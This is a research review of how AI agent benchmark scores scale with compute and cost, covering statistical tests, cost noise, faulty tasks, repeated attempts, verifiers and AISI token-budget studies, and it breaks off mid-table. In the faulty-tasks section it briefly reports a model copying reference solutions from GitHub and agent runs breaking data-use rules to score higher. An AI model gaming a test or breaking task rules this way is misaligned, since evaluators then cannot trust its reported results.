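In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) examined whether published results can show that spending more on an agent raises its success rate. They took records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, and kept 262 entries on seven benchmarks. An entry is one configuration's attempt at a whole benchmark. They recalculated each entry's cost from its token logs at standard prices, drew the cost-accuracy frontier for each benchmark, and tested every step from one frontier entry to the next more expensive one.

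The exact McNemar test compares two agents using only the tasks that one solves and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all m of them favour the same agent is then 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. The agents must therefore differ on at least six tasks before the test can detect a difference at the 5% level. On a benchmark of 48 tasks, that requires a gap in success rate of at least 12.5 percentage points.

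Testing many pairs also increases the chance of finding false differences. The 34 entries on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, form 561 pairs. Even if all the agents were equally good, a 5% threshold could produce up to about 28 false differences. Srinivasan and Menzies used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values (the probabilities of differences at least that large arising by chance) from smallest to largest. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank/561, then accepts that difference and all those ranked before it. This aims to keep the expected share of false differences among those accepted to 5%.

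After correction, 27 of the 35 frontier steps were unresolved, meaning the test could not distinguish the two agents' success rates. The last two columns of the table are in percentage points and apply before the correction.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Unresolved steps | Smallest gap the test can detect | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 48 | 3 of 4 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
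| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 0 of 4 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 2 of 2 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 45 | 7 of 8 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 7 of 9 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 6 of 6 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 33 | 2 of 2 | 18.2 | 22.8 |

The benchmarks' small size explains much of this. On USACO, by far the largest benchmark, every step was resolved. On AssistantBench, the best and worst agents were only 15.2 points apart, so no pair could have passed even the uncorrected test. The correction matters less. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 40.1% of all pairs were unresolved with it and 36.9% without it.

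The most accurate entry on that benchmark cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two agents may still differ in ability. Only 4.8% of pairs on the benchmark had a 90% interval for the difference in score that lay entirely within ten points of zero, so most pairs could still differ by enough to matter. A gap of 14.6 points is seven tasks, so the leader cost about $20 more for each additional repair, which many software teams would pay. The observed gap is the most direct estimate available, though it probably overstates the leader's advantage a little, because the leader had the highest of 34 scores.

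Testing both agents on more tasks is sensible because the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. With about 100 tasks, a single comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 14.6 points. The extra runs would cost a little over $200.

An evaluator with many candidate agents can save money with successive halving, which tests each agent on a small budget, drops the worse half and repeats. In simulations on the same data, after spending about $354, this method had an 80% chance of choosing an affordable agent that the test couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one. Testing every agent on every task cost $5,400. The target is lenient because any agent the test can't distinguish from the best counts as a good choice, even if it is actually worse. The simulations also assumed that the evaluator knew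 the cost of each run in advance.

### Noise in cost

Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every task and found that the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cost typically varied by a factor of 1.34 above or below the average. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to average cost, so measuring cost to the nearest dollar takes more runs for an expensive configuration than for a cheap one.

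A cost difference on one task can easily be noise. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on tidy and messy versions of the same code, with ten runs per task on each version. Depending on the task, agents used from 47% fewer to 44% more input tokens on the tidy version, and the median change was a 4.5% reduction.

A few very long runs can also account for most of the total. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, the median session cost $0.61, but the mean, which determines the total bill, was $9.70, and one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. In one configuration in *When Agents Fail*, the top 5% of runs used about 83% of all tokens, and nearly all the configuration's tokens went to failed attempts.

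Small samples give poor estimates of mean cost when a few runs are very expensive. Suppose 99% of runs cost $1 and 1% cost $100, for a true mean of $1.99. A test of 20 runs has an 82% chance of including no expensive run, which gives an estimate of $1. If it includes exactly one, the estimate is $5.95.

Tokens per success combines the noise in token use with the noise in the pass rate. *Relic* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, gives intervals for both tokens per run and tokens per success. One set-up clearly used more tokens per run than another, with a difference of 2.77 million (95% interval 1.37 to 4.67 million). The difference in tokens per confirmed issue was −0.17 million (interval −1.69 to 0.63 million), so either set-up could be the one that uses fewer tokens per success.

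Accounting errors can be larger than any of this noise. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated one entry's published cost of $489.29 and got $41.76, apparently because the original figure counted cached tokens twice. The choice of tasks can also bias cost estimates. Testing only medium-difficulty tasks, which are useful for telling agents apart, underestimated the cost of the whole software benchmark by 20% because the hardest tasks cost more per attempt.

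### What a sound comparison reports

For a sound comparison, the evaluator runs both configurations several times on the same tasks and reports intervals for the differences in success rate and cost. For skewed costs and for ratios such as cost-of-pass, the evaluator can obtain an interval by repeatedly resampling tasks from the results with replacement and recalculating the figure each time. The evaluator should also state the budget and the stopping rule, because either can create or remove a gap.

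Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had hit the time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex harness than with the simpler Terminus-2. Allowing 32 times as long closed most of the gap, so most of Codex's advantage was speed. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran the tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then reset the limits to a level that didn't affect the final scores.

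Scores also depend on how unfinished runs are graded. Dan and colleagues stopped agents after about 50 minutes and graded whatever code they had written. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 of the 642 tasks, but 65 of those runs passed. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered its score by ten percentage points.

### Faulty tasks

Graders sometimes reject correct work, and recent audits have found many faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing the tasks shifted scores by up to 12 points but moved agents by at most three places in the ranking. Defects also distort cost per success. In an earlier version of the study, Buchanan, Linderman and Re calculated that 28.8% of the tokens used in failed runs at these tasks went to work that the repaired benchmark counts as solvable.

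Extra compute can raise the score only on tasks that agents fail, and faulty tasks tend to be concentrated among them. In OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but after auditing it, withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others let incomplete work pass.

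Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the remaining 642 (99.4%). They conclude that, at that level, small differences between the best systems do not reflect differences in capability.

Weak safeguards can also make a score too high. Before the repairs, one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those once GitHub was blocked. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. An operator who pays for many attempts and keeps the best would have to reject such runs first, or the extra spending might mainly turn up runs that broke the rules.

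Faulty tasks can also make a real gain look smaller. Suppose that 20 of the 100 tasks in the running example reject every correct solution. The cheap path then solves 70 of the 80 solvable tasks, and the expensive path solves 75. The upgrade cuts failures on solvable tasks from 10 to 5, a reduction of half, but the raw scores show a drop from 30 to 25, a reduction of only a sixth. On similar work without faulty tasks, the upgrade would add 6.25 points instead of 5, and each extra success would cost $144 instead of $180.

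## Why ten times the compute can buy only a few points

Suppose the evaluator has ruled out noise and faulty tasks, and the expensive path in the running example raises the success rate from 70% to 75% at ten times the cost. Several mechanisms can produce a gain that small. They have different implications for how much another tenfold increase in spending would raise the success rate and whether the operator could get the same successes more cheaply.

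### Tasks that need a minimum budget

To repair a bug, an agent must read the relevant files, change them and run the tests, all of which uses tokens. In the threshold model, every task has a minimum number of tokens, below which the agent always fails and above which it always succeeds. The success rate at a budget of B tokens is then the share of tasks with thresholds of B or less. Raising the budget to 10B adds only the tasks with thresholds between B and 10B, so the slope of the capability curve depends on how many thresholds lie just above the current budget.

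The table compares two imaginary benchmarks. In the first, the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 100 million tokens. In the second, they form a bell curve on the same scale, centred on 100,000 tokens with a standard deviation of half a power of ten.

| Token budget | Success rate, even spread | Success rate, clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 50% |
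| 1 million | 60% | 98% |
| 10 million | 80% | 100% |

If thresholds are evenly spread, each tenfold increase in tokens adds 20 points. An even spread is plausible for a benchmark that mixes jobs of a few minutes with jobs of many hours, because tasks that take people longer tend to take agents more tokens. If thresholds are clustered, going from 100,000 tokens to 1 million adds 48 points, but going from 1 million to 10 million adds only two because hardly any tasks have thresholds in that range.

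If the two paths in the running example differ only in budget, the five-point gain means that 5% of tasks have thresholds between the two budgets. It doesn't show where the thresholds for the unsolved tasks are, so another tenfold increase could add anywhere from zero to all 25 of the remaining points.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) drew capability curves in a way that matches this model. They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first submitted a correct answer, then plotted the share of runs that had succeeded within each token budget. To judge whether a curve had levelled off, they divided the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), which converts it to points per tenfold increase. They counted anything under one point as weak remaining growth.

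They also separated three ways in which newer models improve: solving tasks that older ones can't (reach), using fewer tokens on the tasks they solve (efficiency), and solving tasks on a larger share of runs (reliability). Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. Better reach means that more tasks have a threshold, and some of those thresholds may be high. A newer model can therefore gain more from a large budget than an older one.

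The threshold model is too simple in at least two respects. A task's threshold varies between runs because an agent's results do. The model also assumes that an agent keeps a correct answer once it has found one. In their main curves, McFadyen and colleagues credit each run with its best submission, even if a worse one follows, so these curves can't fall. When they instead scored runs without feedback by the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. They did not fall on SWE-bench Pro. A curve can also be flat because a limit on turns or time stops the agent before it has used its tokens.

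### Repeated attempts at the same task

An operator can start a new attempt instead of extending a run. If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, the earlier formula for pass@k. On a single task, this rises quickly with k. When p is 0.5, the chance that ten attempts all fail is less than one in a thousand.

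Success rates over a whole benchmark usually rise much more slowly, because p differs between tasks. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of solving each of 70 easy tasks, a 1% chance of solving each of 20 hard ones, and no chance of solving the last 10. On average, it solves 66.7% of the tasks with one attempt at each and 71.9% with ten. Using the 66.7% average as p in the formula would wrongly predict 99.998% after ten attempts.

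The next table assumes that an attempt costs $1 and that a verifier stops the agent at its first success. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Average attempts used | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 70.2% | 1.33 | $9 |
| 10 | 71.9% | 3.65 | $137 |
| 100 | 82.7% | 23.4 | $184 |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 121 | $1,330 |

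Allowing ten attempts instead of one adds 5.2 points, of which 3.5 come from the easy tasks, nearly all on the second attempt. Going from ten attempts to a hundred adds 10.8 points, about twice as much. A task with probability p of success on each attempt typically takes about 1/p attempts, so a task with a 1% chance takes about a hundred. This benchmark has no tasks that typically take between about one attempt and a hundred. A small gain from ten attempts therefore doesn't rule out a larger gain from a hundred, though here a hundred attempts would use more compute per success.

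Allowing ten attempts costs 3.65 times as much as allowing one because the agent stops once it succeeds. It makes its jth attempt only if the first j − 1 have failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(j − 1). Adding these probabilities for all k allowed attempts gives an average of (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p attempts. With ten allowed, the average is 1.05 on an easy task, 9.56 on a hard one and 10 on an impossible one. An operator who always runs all ten gets the same successes but pays $173 for each extra success, compared with $51 with early stopping.

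*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured pass@k, which it calls coverage, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The gain averages about 17 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, so repeated attempts can add much more than a few points when the starting rate is low and tests can identify the successes.

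Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model also cost less than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five attempts solved 29.6% of the problems for a total of $10.80, while the single attempt solved 26.7% for $51. These models are old, but the pattern in the coverage curves is still a standard reference. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k attempts often follows c ≈ exp(ak^b), where a and b are constants fitted to each model and benchmark. Within a model family, the curves had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale but started from different points, so moving from one level of coverage to another took about the same multiple of attempts for each model.

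Coverage follows a slow law even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data on 128 mathematics problems. Failures on fairly easy problems disappear after a few attempts, so problems with a very small chance of success per attempt (p) account for most of the remaining failures. They proved that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the benchmark's failure rate after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). (Here b is positive, unlike the b in the coverage formula.) For example, if b is 0.3, ten times the attempts halves the failure rate. An agent that fails 10% of tasks then gains five points from the first tenfold increase and 2.5 from the next.

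Coverage rises faster if a benchmark has no such concentration of nearly impossible problems. An evaluator can check for one by estimating p for each task and calculating the coverage curve from the estimates. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method predicted the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage curve.

### Choosing an answer without a verifier

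With a perfect verifier, an operator's success rate equals coverage. Without one, the operator has to choose among the answers, and extra attempts can add almost nothing. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers to mathematics problems by majority vote and with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The success rate with the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, a gain of less than one point for a hundred times the compute.

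Voting stops raising the success rate because more votes only make the most common answer more certain to win. In the example with 100 tasks, voting solves nearly all of the 70 easy ones. On a hard task, the correct answer appears in 1% of attempts, so it will lose to any wrong answer that appears more often. If every hard task has such a wrong answer, the success rate levels off at 70%, however many attempts the operator buys.

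Recent methods do better because a language model examines what the agent did. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of runs and score each run on a 20-level scale. They then averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which eliminated the ties that ordinary model graders often produce.

| Benchmark | Runs per task | Average single run | Chosen run | Perfect choice |
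|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The method captured 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench, which is only about three tasks, and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. The three SWE-bench Verified runs came from three different models, and choosing among them added just 1.4 points to the 76.8% that the best model scored by itself.

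Choosing afterwards also rules out early stopping. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that the operator has to pay for every run before choosing one. If a run costs $1, the 3.4-point gain on Terminal-Bench costs about $118 per extra success, not counting the comparisons. A perfect verifier would reduce this to $44 or less. Repeating each comparison 16 times, which also adds to the cost, raised the share of pairs that Gemini ranked correctly only from 74.7% to 77.5%.

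In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used agents to check the work by running programs and inspecting the delivered files. They tested this on five recorded runs of each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and none passed on three, so the choice of run mattered only for the other 36, and a perfect choice would have solved 86 tasks. The checking agents' choices solved 80, compared with 74 for a version of Kwok and colleagues' method that used the same model. However, Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if a passing run was among those tied for first place, so an operator who had to pick one might do slightly worse.

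Other work on agents supports this. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that going from one run to four raised coverage by about 50% in relative terms, but every method of choosing among the runs fell short of that coverage, and some got worse as the number of runs grew. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also concludes that the room for improvement is in choosing among attempts rather than generating them.

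Test suites can also accept wrong solutions. If a suite accepts 2% of them, ten attempts at an impossible task have an 18% chance of producing at least one false success. In the example, the ten impossible tasks would add about 1.8 points of false successes, as much as ten attempts really gain on the hard tasks. The checking agents found a real case, a matrix calculation program that passed the tests but did not meet the task's written accuracy requirement on certain inputs. The benchmark missed the fault because its accuracy tests used only one matrix of each size.

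### Failures that compound over long tasks

Tasks with a tiny p may simply be long. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, where the minutes are the time a skilled person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If a task consists of N equal steps, each succeeds with probability q, and one failure ruins the whole, the chance of success is q^N. In terms of task length t, this becomes

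success = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

This makes restarting very expensive for long tasks. If an attempt costs c dollars per hour of task length, the cost-of-pass, or expected cost of one success, is

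c × t × 2^(t/h).

With a half-life of one hour and a cost of $1 an hour, a one-hour task costs $2 and an eight-hour task $2,048. The true cost would grow even faster, because longer runs cost more per hour. Noticing each failure as soon as it happens would cut the cost of the eight-hour task to about $370, but the cost would still grow exponentially with task length.

Saving verified progress is much more effective. If the operator can divide the eight-hour task into eight one-hour parts and check each before starting the next, each part costs $2 and the whole task costs $16. The million-step system described earlier works the same way, with a vote in place of the check. Many tasks don't divide so neatly, and checking the parts can cost more than doing them.

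Under a constant hazard, making ten times as many attempts adds a roughly fixed amount to the length of task an agent can handle. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task in one attempt. With a verifier, it has the same chance on a 3.9-hour task if it makes ten attempts, and on a 7.2-hour task if it makes a hundred. Each further tenfold increase adds about 3.3 hours. If a benchmark's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it has fewer than half as many tasks between 3.9 and 7.2 hours as between 1 and 3.9. The gain in success rate therefore shrinks with each tenfold increase.

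Ord based the model on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. The half-life curve fitted the data about as well as METR's S-shaped curve, with one fewer adjustable number. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 50% of 59-minute tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. Under the half-life model, the task length for 80% success would be 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

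One objection to this model is that agents recover from errors. A coding agent that breaks a test can read the error message and fix the code, so one bad step needn't end the attempt. Ord himself noted that people do better on long tasks than the model predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 0.4% at twelve hours, but it was actually above 20%.

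In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard either. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a curve that can be written as 2^(−(t/h)^k), where k = 1 gives the original model and k below 1 means the risk of failure declines as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The table compares the two models for an agent with a half-life of one hour, at $1 per hour of task length.

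| Task length | Success, constant hazard | Expected cost | Success, k = 0.6 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | $0.30 | 74% | $0.34 |
| 1 hour | 50% | $2 | 50% | $2 |
| 2 hours | 25% | $8 | 35% | $6 |
| 4 hours | 6% | $64 | 20% | $20 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | $2,048 | 9% | $89 |

With a declining hazard, the eight-hour task takes 1/23 as much compute as the original model implies, but still about 45 times as much as the one-hour task. Short tasks succeed slightly less often than in the original model. Since METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the declining-hazard model does, predictions for very short or very long tasks remain uncertain.

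A declining hazard could reflect differences between tasks rather than agents recovering from errors. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but some tasks are riskier per minute than others. The success rate over the whole set then falls more slowly than any single half-life would imply, because successes on long tasks come mostly from those with lower hazards. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. The same effect slows the coverage curve in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis, where the average of many exponential curves isn't itself exponential.

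A second experiment by Sun and colleagues gives more direct evidence of recovery. The checking agents reported faults to a working agent before it finished. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with this help and 63 without it. It solved 16 tasks only with help and 6 only without, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. On one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about one part in a thousand trillion. A numerical test couldn't distinguish the two, but the checker showed by analysis that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it. Agents can therefore recover from more of their errors when something reveals them, but checking made runs take roughly ten times as long across the benchmarks.

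### Spending that cannot change the outcome

When an operator upgrades every task, most of the extra money usually goes to tasks whose outcomes stay the same. In the running example, the expensive path adds $9 to each of 100 tasks, or $900 in total. If it solves every task the cheap path solves, plus five more, then $630 goes to tasks the cheap path would have solved anyway, $225 to tasks neither path solves, and only $45 to the five tasks that change from failure to success. When an upgrade adds the same cost to every task, the share of the extra spending that changes outcomes equals the gain in success rate, here 5%.

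When an agent can make repeated attempts, a verifier that stops it after the first success can save nearly all the compute that would otherwise go to tasks already solved. In the earlier set of 70 easy, 20 hard and 10 impossible tasks, raising the limit from one attempt to ten adds 265 attempts, of which about four go to easy tasks, 171 to hard ones and 90 to impossible ones. Without early stopping, it would add 900, including 630 on easy tasks. A verifier can't reduce the 90 attempts on impossible tasks because none of them succeeds.

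Impossible tasks are also hard to recognise. The Pythia models in Brown and colleagues' experiments solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each, but their chance of solving a given problem could still be as high as about 0.03%. After only five failures, the chance could be as high as 45%. The agent may therefore be able to solve the three Terminal-Bench tasks that no run passed in Sun and colleagues' data, or the tasks may be faulty. An operator who gives up after a few failures saves money on impossible tasks but misses some hard ones that the agent would have solved with more attempts.

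Extra compute can also turn a success into a failure. Suppose each extra round of work corrects 10% of an agent's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. After many rounds, the two changes balance and the success rate settles at 10/(10 + 5), or 67%. An agent that began at 70% would get slightly worse. If each round spoiled only 2% of right answers, the agent's success rate would climb towards 83%, with a smaller gain each round.

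Li and colleagues found signs of such losses when they made agents keep working until their context reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, but sometimes it fluctuated or fell from the start. When Qwen3-235B worked on search tasks, each increase in context length from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the next increase, to 128,000, did not. Agents also failed some tasks in longer runs that they had solved in shorter ones. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to interference from the accumulated history and partly to chance, because every run started afresh.

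The plateau remained when the agent summarised its progress or a stronger model reviewed its work, though the review raised scores overall. The experiment probably overstates the harm from a large budget in ordinary use. Its harness told the agent to continue when it tried to finish, whereas most harnesses let an agent stop when it considers the task complete and leave the rest of the budget unspent.

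## What larger token budgets have bought

In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published a broad experiment on larger token budgets, the study by McFadyen and colleagues whose capability curves appeared in the last section. The researchers gave agents far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Average gains ranged from almost nothing to about 12 percentage points, and much of the difference comes from where each comparison starts.

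### How the experiment worked

The main experiment tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The newest dates from March 2026, so all six are now well behind the frontier. They worked on five benchmarks in the same simple harness. McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, which cover a partly different group of models.

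| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Token budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical questions | 100 | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Self-contained security exercises | 71 | 50 million |
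| The Last Ones | One long exercise on a simulated network | 1 | 100 million |

The Last Ones comes from a 2026 study by Folkerts and colleagues. It has 32 steps, and an agent gets credit for each stage it reaches.

These budgets count every token, including the context that the harness resends on each turn, so they represent less new work than they seem to. On SWE-bench Pro, a 50-turn limit was equivalent to about 473,000 tokens and a 250-turn limit to about 16 million, or 34 times as many tokens for five times the turns. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the harness condensed the earlier turns, a step called compaction that Codex also uses.

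Agents could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and each model made five runs per task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the agent received only a neutral acknowledgement after each answer. In the other, which McFadyen and colleagues call oracle feedback, it learned whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. A run also ended early if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

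### The gain depends on where the budget starts

McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain when the token budget rose from the level typical of published evaluations to the much larger one in their own experiment. The last column of the next table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Change in budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
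| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the token budget rose by just 37%, so the small gain doesn't mean there is little room for improvement. The gain per tenfold increase in budget was larger than on Humanity's Last Exam. This rate is a rough estimate, because a small gain over a short range varies a lot between models.

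The starting point for Terminal-Bench was also generous. The benchmark limits time rather than tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to estimate how many tokens an agent spends within the limit. The limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The 7.3 million token figure corresponds to the longest limit, and the shorter ones to roughly 1 million.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported much larger gains. It found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, performance improved by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. AISI does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases.

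The percentage gains are almost certainly relative. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was only 11.9 points. Since the curves can't fall, the same runs can't have gained 22 points over the last part of that range. A relative gain of 22% would be about 7.5 points, which is consistent with the 11.9-point total.

On Terminal-Bench, the average success rate for a single run was 65.7% at 10 million tokens. This was a relative gain of 25% over the rate at 1 million, which implies that the rate rose about 13 points from about 53%. The 1.3 points in the June paper are the last part of that rise.

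The success rate on SWE-bench Pro leveled off under this protocol, but the reasons may have little to do with the value of extra compute. With feedback, 68.7% of runs ended in a correct answer and 31.0% ended because the agent kept repeating itself. Only 0.3% ran out of tokens, so raising the limit could have changed the result very little. The experiment also predates the repair of the benchmark's many faulty tasks, so agents that averaged 67% may have had few sound tasks left to solve.

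HealthBench scores levelled off much earlier, within 16,000 tokens for every model. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. An agent answering a medical question without tools has little to check its answer against.

The result is the opposite when a budget stops agents before they can check their work. *AutoDataBench* (September 2026) asks agents to write training tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. An agent can find out how hard its draft is only by running the other model on it, and the longer limit gave it time to do that and adjust the draft. The comparison covers only 24 tasks with two runs each, but the score almost tripled.

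### Whether the curves had levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues also used the last doubling of the budget to measure how fast success was still rising. With a threshold of one point per tenfold increase in budget, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the Cyber CTFs at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the later ones. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving.

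On The Last Ones, two of the five models levelled off before 100 million tokens, for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the exercise.

The one-point standard is also easy to cross by chance. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two extra successes during the last doubling add 0.4 points, which converts to 1.3 points per tenfold increase and counts as continued growth. On FrontierMath, with only 12 tasks, one extra success converts to 5.5 points. Chance may explain why the verdict for both newer Claude models on SWE-bench Pro changed with the feedback condition. The unanimous results on Terminal-Bench and the Cyber CTFs are much harder to attribute to chance.

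If a model's curve never levels off, its score "at high spending" is not well defined, as METR (2026) points out, because there is no natural budget at which to report it.

### Steady gains on cybersecurity tasks

AISI had found the same kind of growth in March 2026, in work with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the average success rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

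In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this regularity by looking at individual tasks. For any one task, the number of tokens an agent needs varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale, so the agent's success rate rises steeply around a particular budget. The benchmark's curve is smooth because this rise happens at different budgets for different tasks, much as in the threshold model.

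With independent retries, success on a single task rises over a much wider range of token budgets. If each attempt has a small, constant chance of success, the slowest tenth of these series of retries take at least 22 times as many attempts to succeed as the fastest tenth. An evaluator therefore can't use a curve for repeated short attempts to predict what one longer run would achieve.

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If such a model cost $10 a run at the higher limit, each extra success would cost at most $40.

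AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success at different token budgets on difficult tasks. The cost was high at small budgets, where agents rarely succeeded, then fell, and finally rose again as more of the money went to runs that could no longer succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the cheapest way to get successes on tasks of that kind, but an operator who values a success more highly may reasonably choose a larger one.

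### What newer models do with a large budget

Newer models generally succeed more often at the largest budgets. McFadyen and colleagues estimated how reach, efficiency and reliability changed with release date for tasks of average difficulty. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, so a single lucky success didn't count. The table converts their estimates into the change from the oldest model to the newest.

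| Benchmark | Tasks within reach (points) | Output tokens per solved task | Success on tasks within reach (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
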